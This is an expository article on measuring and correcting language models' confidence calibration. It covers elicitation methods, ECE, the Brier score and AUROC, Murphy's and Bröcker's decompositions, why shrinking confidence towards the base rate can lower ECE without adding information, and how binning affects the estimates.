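# Better calibration or just lower confidence? Judging methods that correct language models' confidence

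## Confidence, calibration and base rates

When a language model answers a question or forecasts an event, its user often needs to know how far to trust the result. Confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right or that the event will happen. Models' confidence is too high on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average in the answers they favoured, but 79% of those answers were right.

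Researchers have proposed many interventions against this. An intervention is any change meant to improve a model's confidence: a different prompt, a correction after the fact, further training, or an edit to the model's internal activations. Many bring confidence closer to accuracy on average, but that alone does not make the confidence more informative.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Researchers ask the model for a percentage, or have it choose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high" and convert the choice to a number. This method needs no access to the model's internals, and the stated confidence is what users see. However, stated confidence is coarse. Michael and colleagues found that, on one of their question sets, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% of those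 from models built to reason at length before answering.

Token probability avoids the rounding. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the token "B" can serve as its confidence in option B. For longer answers, a researcher can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true" as its confidence. The multiple-choice method is unreliable when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak.

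Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers takes more computation. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the measure of confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question. Where answers were free text, they used a second model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.

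Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A result about one of these measures therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others.

What the confidence is about also matters. When it concerns the model's own answer, the model partly determines the outcome, because a stronger model gets more questions right and should therefore be more confident on the same test. When it concerns an outside event, such as an election result, the outcome does not depend on the model's skill. A forecast of 3% is then as extreme as one of 97%, and overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100%, rather than too high. Michael and colleagues built a test that lies between these cases. The model guesses a person's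 age at death from their sex and the age they have already reached, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Actuarial tables supply the real probability.

### Measuring it

One invented example can illustrate all the standard measures. A model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It states 95% confidence on 50 of them, and 45 of those answers are right. It states 75% confidence on the other 50, and 25 of those are right.

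The base rate is the share of answers in a test set that are right, or the share of forecast events that happen. Here it is 70%.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Formally, E[y | p] = p for every confidence level p that the model uses, where y is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. The model in the example is not calibrated, because only 90% of its claims at 95% confidence are true, and only half of its claims at 75%.

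A reliability diagram plots the success rate at each confidence level against that level. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The two points in the example both lie below it, which indicates overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Its value depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the groups. In the example, the gaps are 5 and 25 points, so ECE is 0.15.

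The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The mean over all 100 answers is 0.203. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it splits exactly into parts that measure each.

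AUROC is one measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance level. In the example it is 0.74. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

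### The forecaster who always states the base rate

Replacing all 100 confidences with 70% shrinks the reliability diagram to a single point on the diagonal and lowers ECE from 0.15 to zero. AUROC falls to 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. The user loses the only useful information in the original confidences, a hint about which half of the answers to check. The Brier score gets slightly worse, rising from 0.203 to 0.210.

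This case appears often in the literature. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use it to show that a perfectly calibrated classifier need not be accurate. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a version for classifiers with many classes and calls it "absurd". Replacing the model's top probability on every item with its overall accuracy brings ECE to zero but removes all information about individual items. Foster and Hart (2022) give the sharpest version in *Calibeating*, where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

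Conversely, confidence scores can rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical participant who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The AUROC would be 1, yet every response given 99% confidence would be wrong.

A fall in ECE can therefore mean that the intervention helped the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or that it moved the model some way towards the forecaster who says 70% to everything. Published studies often report the fall without the figures needed to tell which happened.

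### Lowering, narrowing and reordering

When a model is said to have become "less overconfident", the intervention may have lowered all its confidences, narrowed their spread, or reordered them so that different answers rank highest. The table applies each change to the invented example, with two further cases for comparison.

| Change | Higher group | Lower group | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
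| None | 95% (45 of 50 right) | 75% (25 of 50 right) | 0.15 | 0.203 | 0.74 |
| All confidences 15 points lower | 80% (45 right) | 60% (25 right) | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.74 |
| Spread halved, same average | 90% (45 right) | 80% (25 right) | 0.15 | 0.215 | 0.74 |
| Everything moved to the base rate | 70% (45 right) | 70% (25 right) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Better ordering, same two levels | 95% (49 right) | 75% (21 right) | 0.18 | 0.187 | 0.83 |
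| Each level replaced by its success rate | 90% (45 right) | 50% (25 right) | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 |

Lowering confidence helps here because the average, 85%, was 15 points too high. Narrowing the gap between the two confidence levels does not help on its own, since they were already closer together than the corresponding success rates. Only the better ordering improves discrimination, but it makes ECE worse, so a study that reported ECE alone would count it as a harm.

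Medical statisticians have long distinguished between level, spread and order. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, measure the level of a set of risk estimates by a "calibration intercept", their spread by a "calibration slope", and their order by AUROC. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, and narrowing them is then the right correction. They describe a model for coronary artery disease that was wrong in both level and spread when doctors in Innsbruck tried it on new patients, because it overestimated risk in general and its estimates were too extreme. Spread is the easiest of the three to misclassify. Stevens and Poppe, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2020), note that the paper usually credited with the calibration slope did not mention calibration, only "spread", and that later authors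 have counted it sometimes under calibration and sometimes under discrimination.

### Why instruction training produces overconfidence

Much of the overconfidence in language models comes from post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated on questions they answer directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using token probabilities. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 0.13. In the smaller of two Gemma 3 models, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38. The chat format increased ECE slightly more, which the paper attributes to "ownership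 bias". When models were asked whether a given answer was true, their probability of "true" was 16 points higher on average if the prompt presented the answer as the model's own than if it came from the user.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why pretrained models start out well calibrated. Pretraining minimises the logarithmic scoring rule, which is a proper one. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its training loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this concentrates probability on whatever earns the most. Suppose one answer is right with probability 0.6 and its rival with probability 0.4. A model that samples them in those proportions earns an expected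 reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.6, so maximising reward pushes the model towards more certainty than the evidence supports.

Experiments fit this account fairly well. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the one further trained on human preferences between answers was badly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models under a range of rewards, and the reward for correctness alone left the most overconfidence. Human taste may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the reward models used in this training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether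 or not they are correct. Some of the overconfidence is present before reinforcement learning, though. On mathematical problems, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECE above 0.3 in every model it tested before any such training, and the training then made the overconfidence worse.

Evidence from a related kind of training suggests that the damage may be mostly to the level of confidence rather than its order. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) followed a model through five rounds of training on its own output. Confidence rose by about 5 points relative to accuracy, while AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, fell only from 0.711 to 0.704. The order did get worse among the answers the model was most confident in, so the shift was not purely one of level. Where most of the harm is to the level, a formula that lowers every confidence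 can undo most of it.

### What counts as a real improvement

Whether such a repair is a real improvement depends on what the confidence is for. It clearly is one for someone who has to act on the number. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize this view in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who treats them as true probabilities, and has nothing else to go on, could have done better by consistently swapping one action for another. On this view, any fall in miscalibration is a real gain, whatever produced it.

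Poor calibration can have large practical effects. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models that predict the risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the calibrated model. Rescaling the overestimated risks would have spared many men an unnecessary intervention without adding any information about individual patients.

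For someone asking whether a model knows more about its own reliability, a calibration gain that a fixed formula could have produced is no evidence that it does. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run with no knowledge of the weather. They also describe a correction anyone can make once the outcomes are known. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, each 70% becomes 40%. The days stay sorted as before, and the forecaster's expertise lies in that sorting. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. Formulas fitted on half the data brought nearly every method of obtaining confidence to a low ECE, including methods whose raw confidence had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

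Foster and Hart call calibration a useful property that fails as a test of expertise. An example from Bairaktari and colleagues shows how both can be true. A calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the rest, and a listener who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days chooses correctly 80% of the time. A constant forecast of 50% would be just as well calibrated, and the listener could not have used that forecast any better, but would choose correctly only half the time.

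A correction formula is usually fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, but its user may have none from the task at hand. Some methods don't need marked answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe one from 2025 that uses the better-calibrated base model to guide the calibration of its post-trained version. A prompt or formula that brings confidence to the right level without marked answers is useful even if it leaves the order unchanged, which supports the practical reading. But the order still limits how far it can lower the Brier score. In the invented example, relabelling the two original groups cannot bring the score below 0.17, while relabelling with the better ordering brings it to 0.13.

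## What scoring theory says about shrinking confidence

In the invented example of 100 answers with 70 right, relabelling the two confidence groups could not bring the Brier score below 0.17. That limit follows from an identity that splits the score into a part that relabelling can remove and a part that it can't. Meteorologists found the identity while studying how to judge weather forecasts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) credits Sanders with a two-part version from 1963. Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) gave the three-part version that is now standard.

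### Murphy's identity

Sort a model's answers into groups, one for each confidence level it uses. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all the answers, pₖ the confidence the model gave, and fₖ the share of the group's answers that are right. Let b be the base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum is the reliability error, the part of the score due to miscalibration. The second is the resolution, which increases as the success rates at each confidence level move further from the base rate. The last term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty. Low reliability error and high resolution both improve the score.

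Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a shorter proof in two steps.

The first step is to find the mean squared error within one group. For each answer, the error y − pₖ equals (y − fₖ) + (fₖ − pₖ). Squaring this sum gives a cross term, 2(y − fₖ)(fₖ − pₖ), which averages to zero because fₖ − pₖ is constant within the group and y averages to fₖ. Since y is either 1 or 0, the average of (y − fₖ)² is fₖ(1 − fₖ). The group's mean squared error is therefore fₖ(1 − fₖ) + (pₖ − fₖ)².

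The second step averages over the groups. The terms (pₖ − fₖ)² average to the reliability error, which leaves Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ). Because the groups' success rates average to b, this remainder equals b − Σ wₖfₖ², and the resolution equals Σ wₖfₖ² − b². The remainder is therefore b(1 − b) minus the resolution, which completes the proof.

The rest of this section uses a new invented example, in which a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives 90% confidence on 80 of the answers and gets 52 of those right (65%). It gives 70% confidence on the other 20 and gets 8 right (40%).

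- Reliability error: 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.65)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.40)² = 0.068
- Resolution: 0.8 × (0.65 − 0.60)² + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.60)² = 0.010
- Uncertainty term: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240
- Brier score: 0.068 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.298

ECE is 0.26 and AUROC is 0.583. The model is badly overconfident, but its confidence carries a little information, since answers given at 70% confidence are wrong more often than those given at 90%.

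Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term can also be computed from the Brier scores of three forecasts: the original confidences, a recalibrated version that replaces each confidence level with its success rate, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Here they score 0.298, 0.230 and 0.240. The reliability error is the amount by which recalibration lowers the original score, 0.298 − 0.230. The resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated version scores below the constant forecast, 0.240 − 0.230. The uncertainty term is the constant forecast's score, 0.240.

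Siegert applied this to real forecasts of whether each European summer from 1983 to 2009 would be warmer than the one before. The original forecasts scored 0.139, the recalibrated ones 0.116 and the constant forecast 0.241, which gives a reliability error of about 0.02 and a resolution of 0.125. That resolution is more than twelve times the invented model's, and the two are comparable because their uncertainty terms are almost equal. Twenty-seven summers is a small sample, but the comparison gives a rough idea of the resolution that informative forecasts can have.

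*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) states the same idea more generally. Calibration error is the amount by which the best possible post-processing could lower a model's loss, and "refinement error" is the loss that remains. For the Brier score, refinement error is the uncertainty term minus the resolution, which is 0.230 in the example.

An intervention that changes the answers as well as the confidence can also change the uncertainty term. This term peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right and falls towards zero as accuracy nears 0 or 100%. If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the term drops from 0.24 to 0.16, and the Brier score can improve even if the model has become no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. If accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, the term grows from 0.21 to 0.25, so the model may get a worse Brier score despite being more accurate.

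### The same split for every proper score

None of this depends on squaring the errors. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule splits in the same way. A proper rule is strictly proper if no other report scores as well as the true probability.

The proof uses two quantities. Let s(p, q) be the expected score of a forecaster who states p when the true probability is q, with lower scores better. The entropy, e(q) = s(q, q), is the expected score for stating the truth. The divergence, d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q), is the penalty for stating p instead, and it is never negative. Write f for the success rate at whatever confidence p the model gives, and E for an average over all answers. Then

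expected score = E d(p, f) − E d(b, f) + e(b)

The average score again splits into the reliability error, the resolution and the uncertainty term. At any one confidence level, the expected score s(p, f) equals e(f) + d(p, f) by definition. The average of d(p, f) is the reliability error, which leaves the average of e(f). By the same definition, e(f) = s(b, f) − d(b, f). Because s(b, f) is a straight-line function of f, and f averages to b, the average of s(b, f) is s(b, b), which is e(b). The average of e(f) is therefore the uncertainty term, e(b), minus the resolution, which is the average of d(b, f).

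For the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)² and the entropy is q(1 − q), which gives Murphy's identity. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its entropy is Shannon entropy. In natural logarithms, the example scores 0.873, which is a reliability error of 0.220, minus a resolution of 0.020, plus an uncertainty term of 0.673. The reliability error is again far larger than the resolution, the other term that the model's confidence affects.

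Bröcker's result covers forecasts with any finite number of possible outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine. Bröcker notes that DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar split in 1982 for outcomes with only two values, like right and wrong, and that atmospheric scientists had largely overlooked it.

### A rule that sees only the number cannot add information

Many interventions amount to a rule that converts the model's confidence into another number, and no such rule can raise resolution. Examples include subtracting 20 points and temperature scaling of a single yes-or-no probability, which divides its log-odds by a constant.

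A one-to-one rule, which never gives two different confidences the same new value, leaves resolution unchanged. It changes each group's label pₖ but keeps the same answers in the group, so the group's share of all answers, wₖ, and its success rate, fₖ, stay the same. Resolution, Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)², depends only on these and the overall success rate b, which doesn't change either.

Any other rule merges some groups. Suppose it gives groups 1 and 2 the same new confidence. Their joint share is w = w₁ + w₂ and their joint success rate is f = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂)/w. Before the merger they contributed w₁(f₁ − b)² + w₂(f₂ − b)² to resolution, and afterwards they contribute w(f − b)². Expanding the squares shows that the loss is

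w₁(f₁ − f)² + w₂(f₂ − f)²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the two groups had the same success rate. The same argument applies to each further merger. In the example, merging the two groups lowers resolution by 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010, to zero.

Rounding also merges groups. A model that states its confidence only in multiples of five may be discarding distinctions it could have reported, and no later formula can recover them from the rounded figures.

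Bröcker proves the general version for every strictly proper score. If the new confidence is a function of the old one, its resolution equals the old resolution minus an average divergence, so it can't be higher. The proof also covers new confidences that could be reproduced by random draws based on the old ones, so adding noise to a confidence can't raise its resolution either. Prompting a language model to restate its confidence may do little more than add such noise.

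*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows where more resolution could come from by comparing the forecast with everything the forecaster could have known. In its example, an event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the rest, and the forecaster can see which case applies but says 50% every time. The forecast is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from information the forecaster had but didn't use, and 0.09 is chance that nobody could remove with the same inputs. Recalibration removes neither part. Removing the 0.16 requires producing a different score from the original inputs, and reducing the 0.09 requires richer inputs or better data.

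For a language model, the missing information may lie in the question, the text of the answer, the model's internal activations or the agreement among repeated samples. An intervention adds resolution when it uses such information to separate answers that previously had the same confidence. Suppose a second look at the 80 answers given 90% confidence splits them into two groups of 40, one with 34 right and the other with 18. The success rates are then 85% and 45%, compared with 65% for all 80 together, and resolution rises by 0.8 × 0.20² = 0.032, to 0.042. Splitting the answers at random would not raise resolution, except by chance in a small sample.

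The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a gain from prompts, since a model that critiques its own answer processes the question again and may find an error. It also doesn't rule out a gain from a formula that lowers confidence more on legal questions than on historical ones, because the subject is extra information about the question. But anyone who claims such a gain has to show that the groups changed. If the new confidence can be calculated from the old confidence alone, the intervention has only relabeled the groups.

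### Why resolution and AUROC differ

Resolution does not depend on whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If we swap the two confidence levels in the example, so that the model gives 70% to the group of 80 and 90% to the group of 20, the groups and their success rates stay the same, so resolution remains 0.010. AUROC falls from 0.583 to 0.417, below chance, because the model is now more confident in the group with the lower success rate.

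The swap also lowers ECE, from 0.26 to 0.14, and the Brier score, from 0.298 to 0.282. Most answers now have the lower label, which is closer to their success rate, and this outweighs the severe overconfidence on the other 20. Both measures can therefore improve while the order gets worse.

Prati and Johari give the extreme case, a classifier that puts 0% on everything true and 100% on everything false. It has the highest possible resolution, equal to the uncertainty term, and a reliability error of 1. Its confidences are wrong every time if taken at face value, but a user who knew they were inverted could reverse them to get a perfect forecast. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, likewise counts forecasts as having resolution even when they are wrong, provided they separate one type of outcome from another.

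AUROC measures whether confidence, as given, tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold varies. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so adjusting them by any strictly increasing rule leaves the curve and the area unchanged. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists this property among the basic facts about the measure.

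*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses this property to compare two sources of confidence. Across the models it tested, AUROC was 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence from temperature-scaled token probabilities. The token probabilities also had lower ECE, at 0.03 to 0.11 against 0.16 to 0.27, but in that comparison only they had been corrected. AUROC is the fairer comparison, because an order-preserving correction could not have produced the difference. Even after recalibration, stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, beyond what the token probabilities predicted. This is evidence that stated confidence carries separate information about the model's behaviour, though not necessarily about whether its answers were right.

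Monotone recalibration is any rule that never reverses the order of confidences. If it merges some of them, AUROC can change in either direction. Merging the two groups in their original order lowers it from 0.583 to 0.5. Merging them after the swap raises it from 0.417 to 0.5, even though this destroys all the resolution. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, makes the kind of merger that raises AUROC. It pools neighbouring levels wherever the success rate falls as confidence rises, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that the ROC curve may change as a result. A small rise in AUROC after such a correction is therefore not a sign of new information, and neither is a rise produced by a rule that corrects an inverted order.

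The measures also differ in how they weigh a gap between groups. With only two confidence levels, both have short formulas:

resolution = w₁w₂(f₁ − f₂)²

AUROC = 0.5 + w₁w₂(f₁ − f₂) / [2b(1 − b)]

where group 1 has the higher confidence. Resolution depends on the square of the gap in success rates, so it favours a method that finds a few answers that are almost certainly wrong. AUROC depends on the gap itself and gives more credit to a mild distinction across many answers. Suppose one method flags 10 of the 100 answers, all of them wrong, and treats the other 90 alike. Its resolution is 0.040 and its AUROC 0.625. Another method divides the answers in half, with 37 right in one half and 23 in the other. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.646, but its resolution is only 0.020. Someone who can check just ten answers would prefer the first method.

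Comparing resolution across test sets also requires care, because its maximum, b(1 − b), depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time can score at most 0.0475, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Dividing resolution by b(1 − b) gives the share of the maximum that the model achieves, about 4% in the main example. AUROC doesn't need this adjustment because, as Prati and Johari show, it depends on how confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, but not on how many there are of each.

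### What shrinking does to the Brier score

Confidence compression means moving confidences closer together without adding information about which answers are right. Its simplest form moves each one part of the way to the base rate:

p′ = b + λ(p − b)

With λ = 1 nothing changes, with λ = 0.5 every confidence moves halfway to the base rate, and with λ = 0 they all equal it. To find the new Brier score, write the error as p′ − y = λ(p − b) − (y − b) and square it:

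(p′ − y)² = λ²(p − b)² − 2λ(p − b)(y − b) + (y − b)²

Now average over all answers. The last term becomes b(1 − b). Because y − b averages to zero, the average of (p − b)(y − b) is the covariance of confidence and outcome, Cov(p, y), which is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence. The result is

Brier score = b(1 − b) + λ²E(p − b)² − 2λCov(p, y)

This is a parabola in λ. Setting its slope to zero gives the best amount of shrinking, λ* = Cov(p, y) / E(p − b)².

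In the example, E(p − b)² is 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.074, and the covariance is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008. Halving each confidence level's distance from 60% turns 90% into 75% and 70% into 65%. The Brier score falls from 0.298 to 0.24 + 0.0185 − 0.008 = 0.2505, and ECE falls from 0.26 to 0.13. Both would look like solid progress in a results table, but resolution stays at 0.010 and AUROC at 0.583, so the whole improvement in the Brier score comes from a smaller reliability error.

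The formula also shows when shrinking hurts. For a calibrated model, the covariance equals E(p − b)², so λ* is 1 and any shrinking adds (1 − λ)² times the resolution to the Brier score. For an underconfident model, λ* can be above 1, in which case its confidences should move away from the base rate. When λ* is below one half, always forecasting the base rate beats using the original confidences. In the example λ* is only 0.108, so a user would get a better Brier score by ignoring the model's confidence than by using it unchanged.

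Even the best shrinking recovers little of the information in the model's confidences. With λ = 0.108, the two confidences become 63.2% and 61.1%, and the Brier score is 0.2391. That is 0.0009 better than the constant forecast, while relabelling could have gained 0.010. Shrinking can't bring the 20 weaker answers down to 40%, where they should be, because their confidence starts above the base rate and shrinking towards that rate never takes it lower.

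Subtracting 26 points from both confidences works far better. They become 64% and 44%, and the Brier score is 0.2304, almost at the floor of 0.230. E(p − b)² is the variance of the confidences plus the squared difference between their average and the base rate. Here that is 0.0064 + 0.0676, so nearly all of the error comes from the average being too high, which subtracting 26 points corrects. As in the earlier example, the confidences were already too close together, so shrinking helped only by lowering them.

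The target matters for the same reason. Some interventions pull confidence towards 50% rather than towards the base rate, which their users may not know. In the example, halving the distance to 50% gives confidences of 70% and 60%, with a Brier score of 0.240. Halving the distance to the true base rate gives a worse score of 0.2505. The 50% target does better here because it happens to be lower and so corrects more of the excess confidence. With a base rate of 90%, it could easily have lowered confidence too far.

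The covariance in the formula comes from another way of splitting the Brier score, due to the psychologist Frank Yates in 1982:

Brier score = Var(p) + Var(y) − 2Cov(p, y) + (average p − b)²

Making Var(p) as small as possible does not generally give the best score. Hebling Vieira quotes Yates's warning about constant forecasts: "This strategy would make the covariance term zero, too." Hebling Vieira rearranges the terms to show that a perfect forecaster's confidences vary as much as the outcomes do. For an imperfect forecaster, the best standard deviation is that of the outcomes multiplied by the correlation between confidence and outcome. In the example, the best value is 0.10, while the model's is 0.08.

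### When the better method has the worse ECE

Suppose a different method, tested on the same 100 answers, separates right answers from wrong ones much better but remains overconfident. It gives 95% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. The table compares it with the original confidences and several ways of compressing or relabelling them.

| Version | Confidences | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
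|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% and 70% | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.298 | 0.26 | 0.583 |
| Distance to 60% halved | 75% and 65% | 0.0205 | 0.010 | 0.2505 | 0.13 | 0.583 |
| Groups relabelled | 65% and 55% | 0.0045 | 0.010 | 0.2345 | 0.03 | 0.583 |
| Constant forecast | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Better sorting | 95% and 60% | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.196 | 0.175 | 0.8125 |

The constant forecast ranks first on ECE, and the better-sorting method ranks behind all three altered versions of the original. But the better-sorting method ranks first on the Brier score and also on the logarithmic score, with 0.570 against 0.662 for the relabelled groups. Its remaining fault is also the easier one to repair. Relabelling its groups as 90% and 30% would lower its Brier score to 0.150, while no relabelling of the original groups gets below 0.230.

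The Brier score can also improve when a forecast loses information. It falls from 0.298 to 0.240 when the constant forecast replaces the original confidences, which removes all the information. A lower Brier score means that the numbers are better to use as they stand, but the gain may come entirely from lower reliability error. Bröcker makes the general point that a proper score need not favour the more informative of two miscalibrated forecasts, because poor calibration in one can outweigh poor resolution in the other.

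A reader can check a Brier score against the base rate, b. A score above b(1 − b) is worse than the constant forecast's, and a score just below it is little evidence that the confidence values, as they stand, carry useful information. If the ECE is also reported, the reader can compute a minimum for resolution. The reliability error is at least the square of the ECE, because the average of squared gaps is never less than the square of the average gap. By Murphy's identity, resolution is then at least b(1 − b) + ECE² − Brier score, provided that all the figures use the same groups. For the better-sorting method this minimum is 0.074, well above the resolution of 0.010 for every version that kept the original groups.

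Some results in *Truth in Contrast* (2026) come close to those of a constant forecast. The paper tested CFP, a method that uses a language model's likelihoods to estimate whether statements are true. On average, CFP had the lowest ECE (0.115) and the lowest Brier score (0.241) of the methods compared. In Hindi and Thai, however, its low ECE came with weak discrimination and a Brier score near 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. The paper attributes the low ECE partly to confidence compression rather than to a stronger signal of what is true. Other methods also discriminated poorly in those two languages, so the model may have contained little information about which statements were true.

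In a second comparison in *Truth in Contrast*, calibration improved while discrimination got worse. When the researchers switched from base models without a chat template to instruction-tuned models with one, CFP's ECE, the usual measure of calibration, improved from 0.140 to 0.088, but its AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.652. The change of model and format made the order of the confidences worse, which a strictly increasing rule could not have done because it preserves their order.

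## Estimating the decomposition from test results

Murphy's identity is exact if a model uses a few confidence levels and we know the true success rate at each. In a real test, token probabilities can differ on every answer, and a model that outputs only round numbers may use some of them just a few times. We then have to estimate the three terms, and the estimation method can create an apparent improvement or hide a real one.

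### Grouping answers into bins

The usual method divides the confidence scale from 0 to 100% into bins, often ten of equal width. The analyst computes each bin's average confidence and success rate, then substitutes them into the identity as pₖ and fₖ.

The number of bins is arbitrary, but it affects the estimates. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, plots the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three reliability diagrams look drastically different. Resolution is zero with a single bin, however informative the confidences are. If every answer has its own bin, each success rate is 0 or 100%, so resolution reaches its maximum, b(1 − b), even if the confidences are random.

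Binning also hides differences between answers in the same bin. Suppose a model gives 92% confidence to 50 answers and gets 35 right, and gives 98% to another 50 and gets 49 right. A bin from 90 to 100% contains all 100 answers, with an average confidence of 95% and a success rate of 84%. The reliability error is then 0.0121, the resolution is zero and the uncertainty term is 0.1344. These add up to 0.1465, but the actual Brier score is 0.1390.

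Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the two terms that close this gap:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty term + V − C

Here V is the average of (p − pₖ)² over all answers, and C is the average of 2(p − pₖ)(y − fₖ), where pₖ and fₖ are the values for the answer's bin. The decomposition follows because the mean squared error in a bin equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. The error is p − y, so its variance is the variance of p plus the variance of y, minus twice their covariance. Averaged over all answers, the squared mean error and the variance of y give Murphy's three terms, the variance of p gives V, and twice the covariance gives C.

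In the example, V is 0.0009 and C is 0.0084, which brings 0.1465 down to 0.1390. The resolution is 0.0196 when the two original confidence levels are kept apart, but zero when they share a bin. Language models often state confidences near the top of the scale, so a single bin can easily contain most of their answers.

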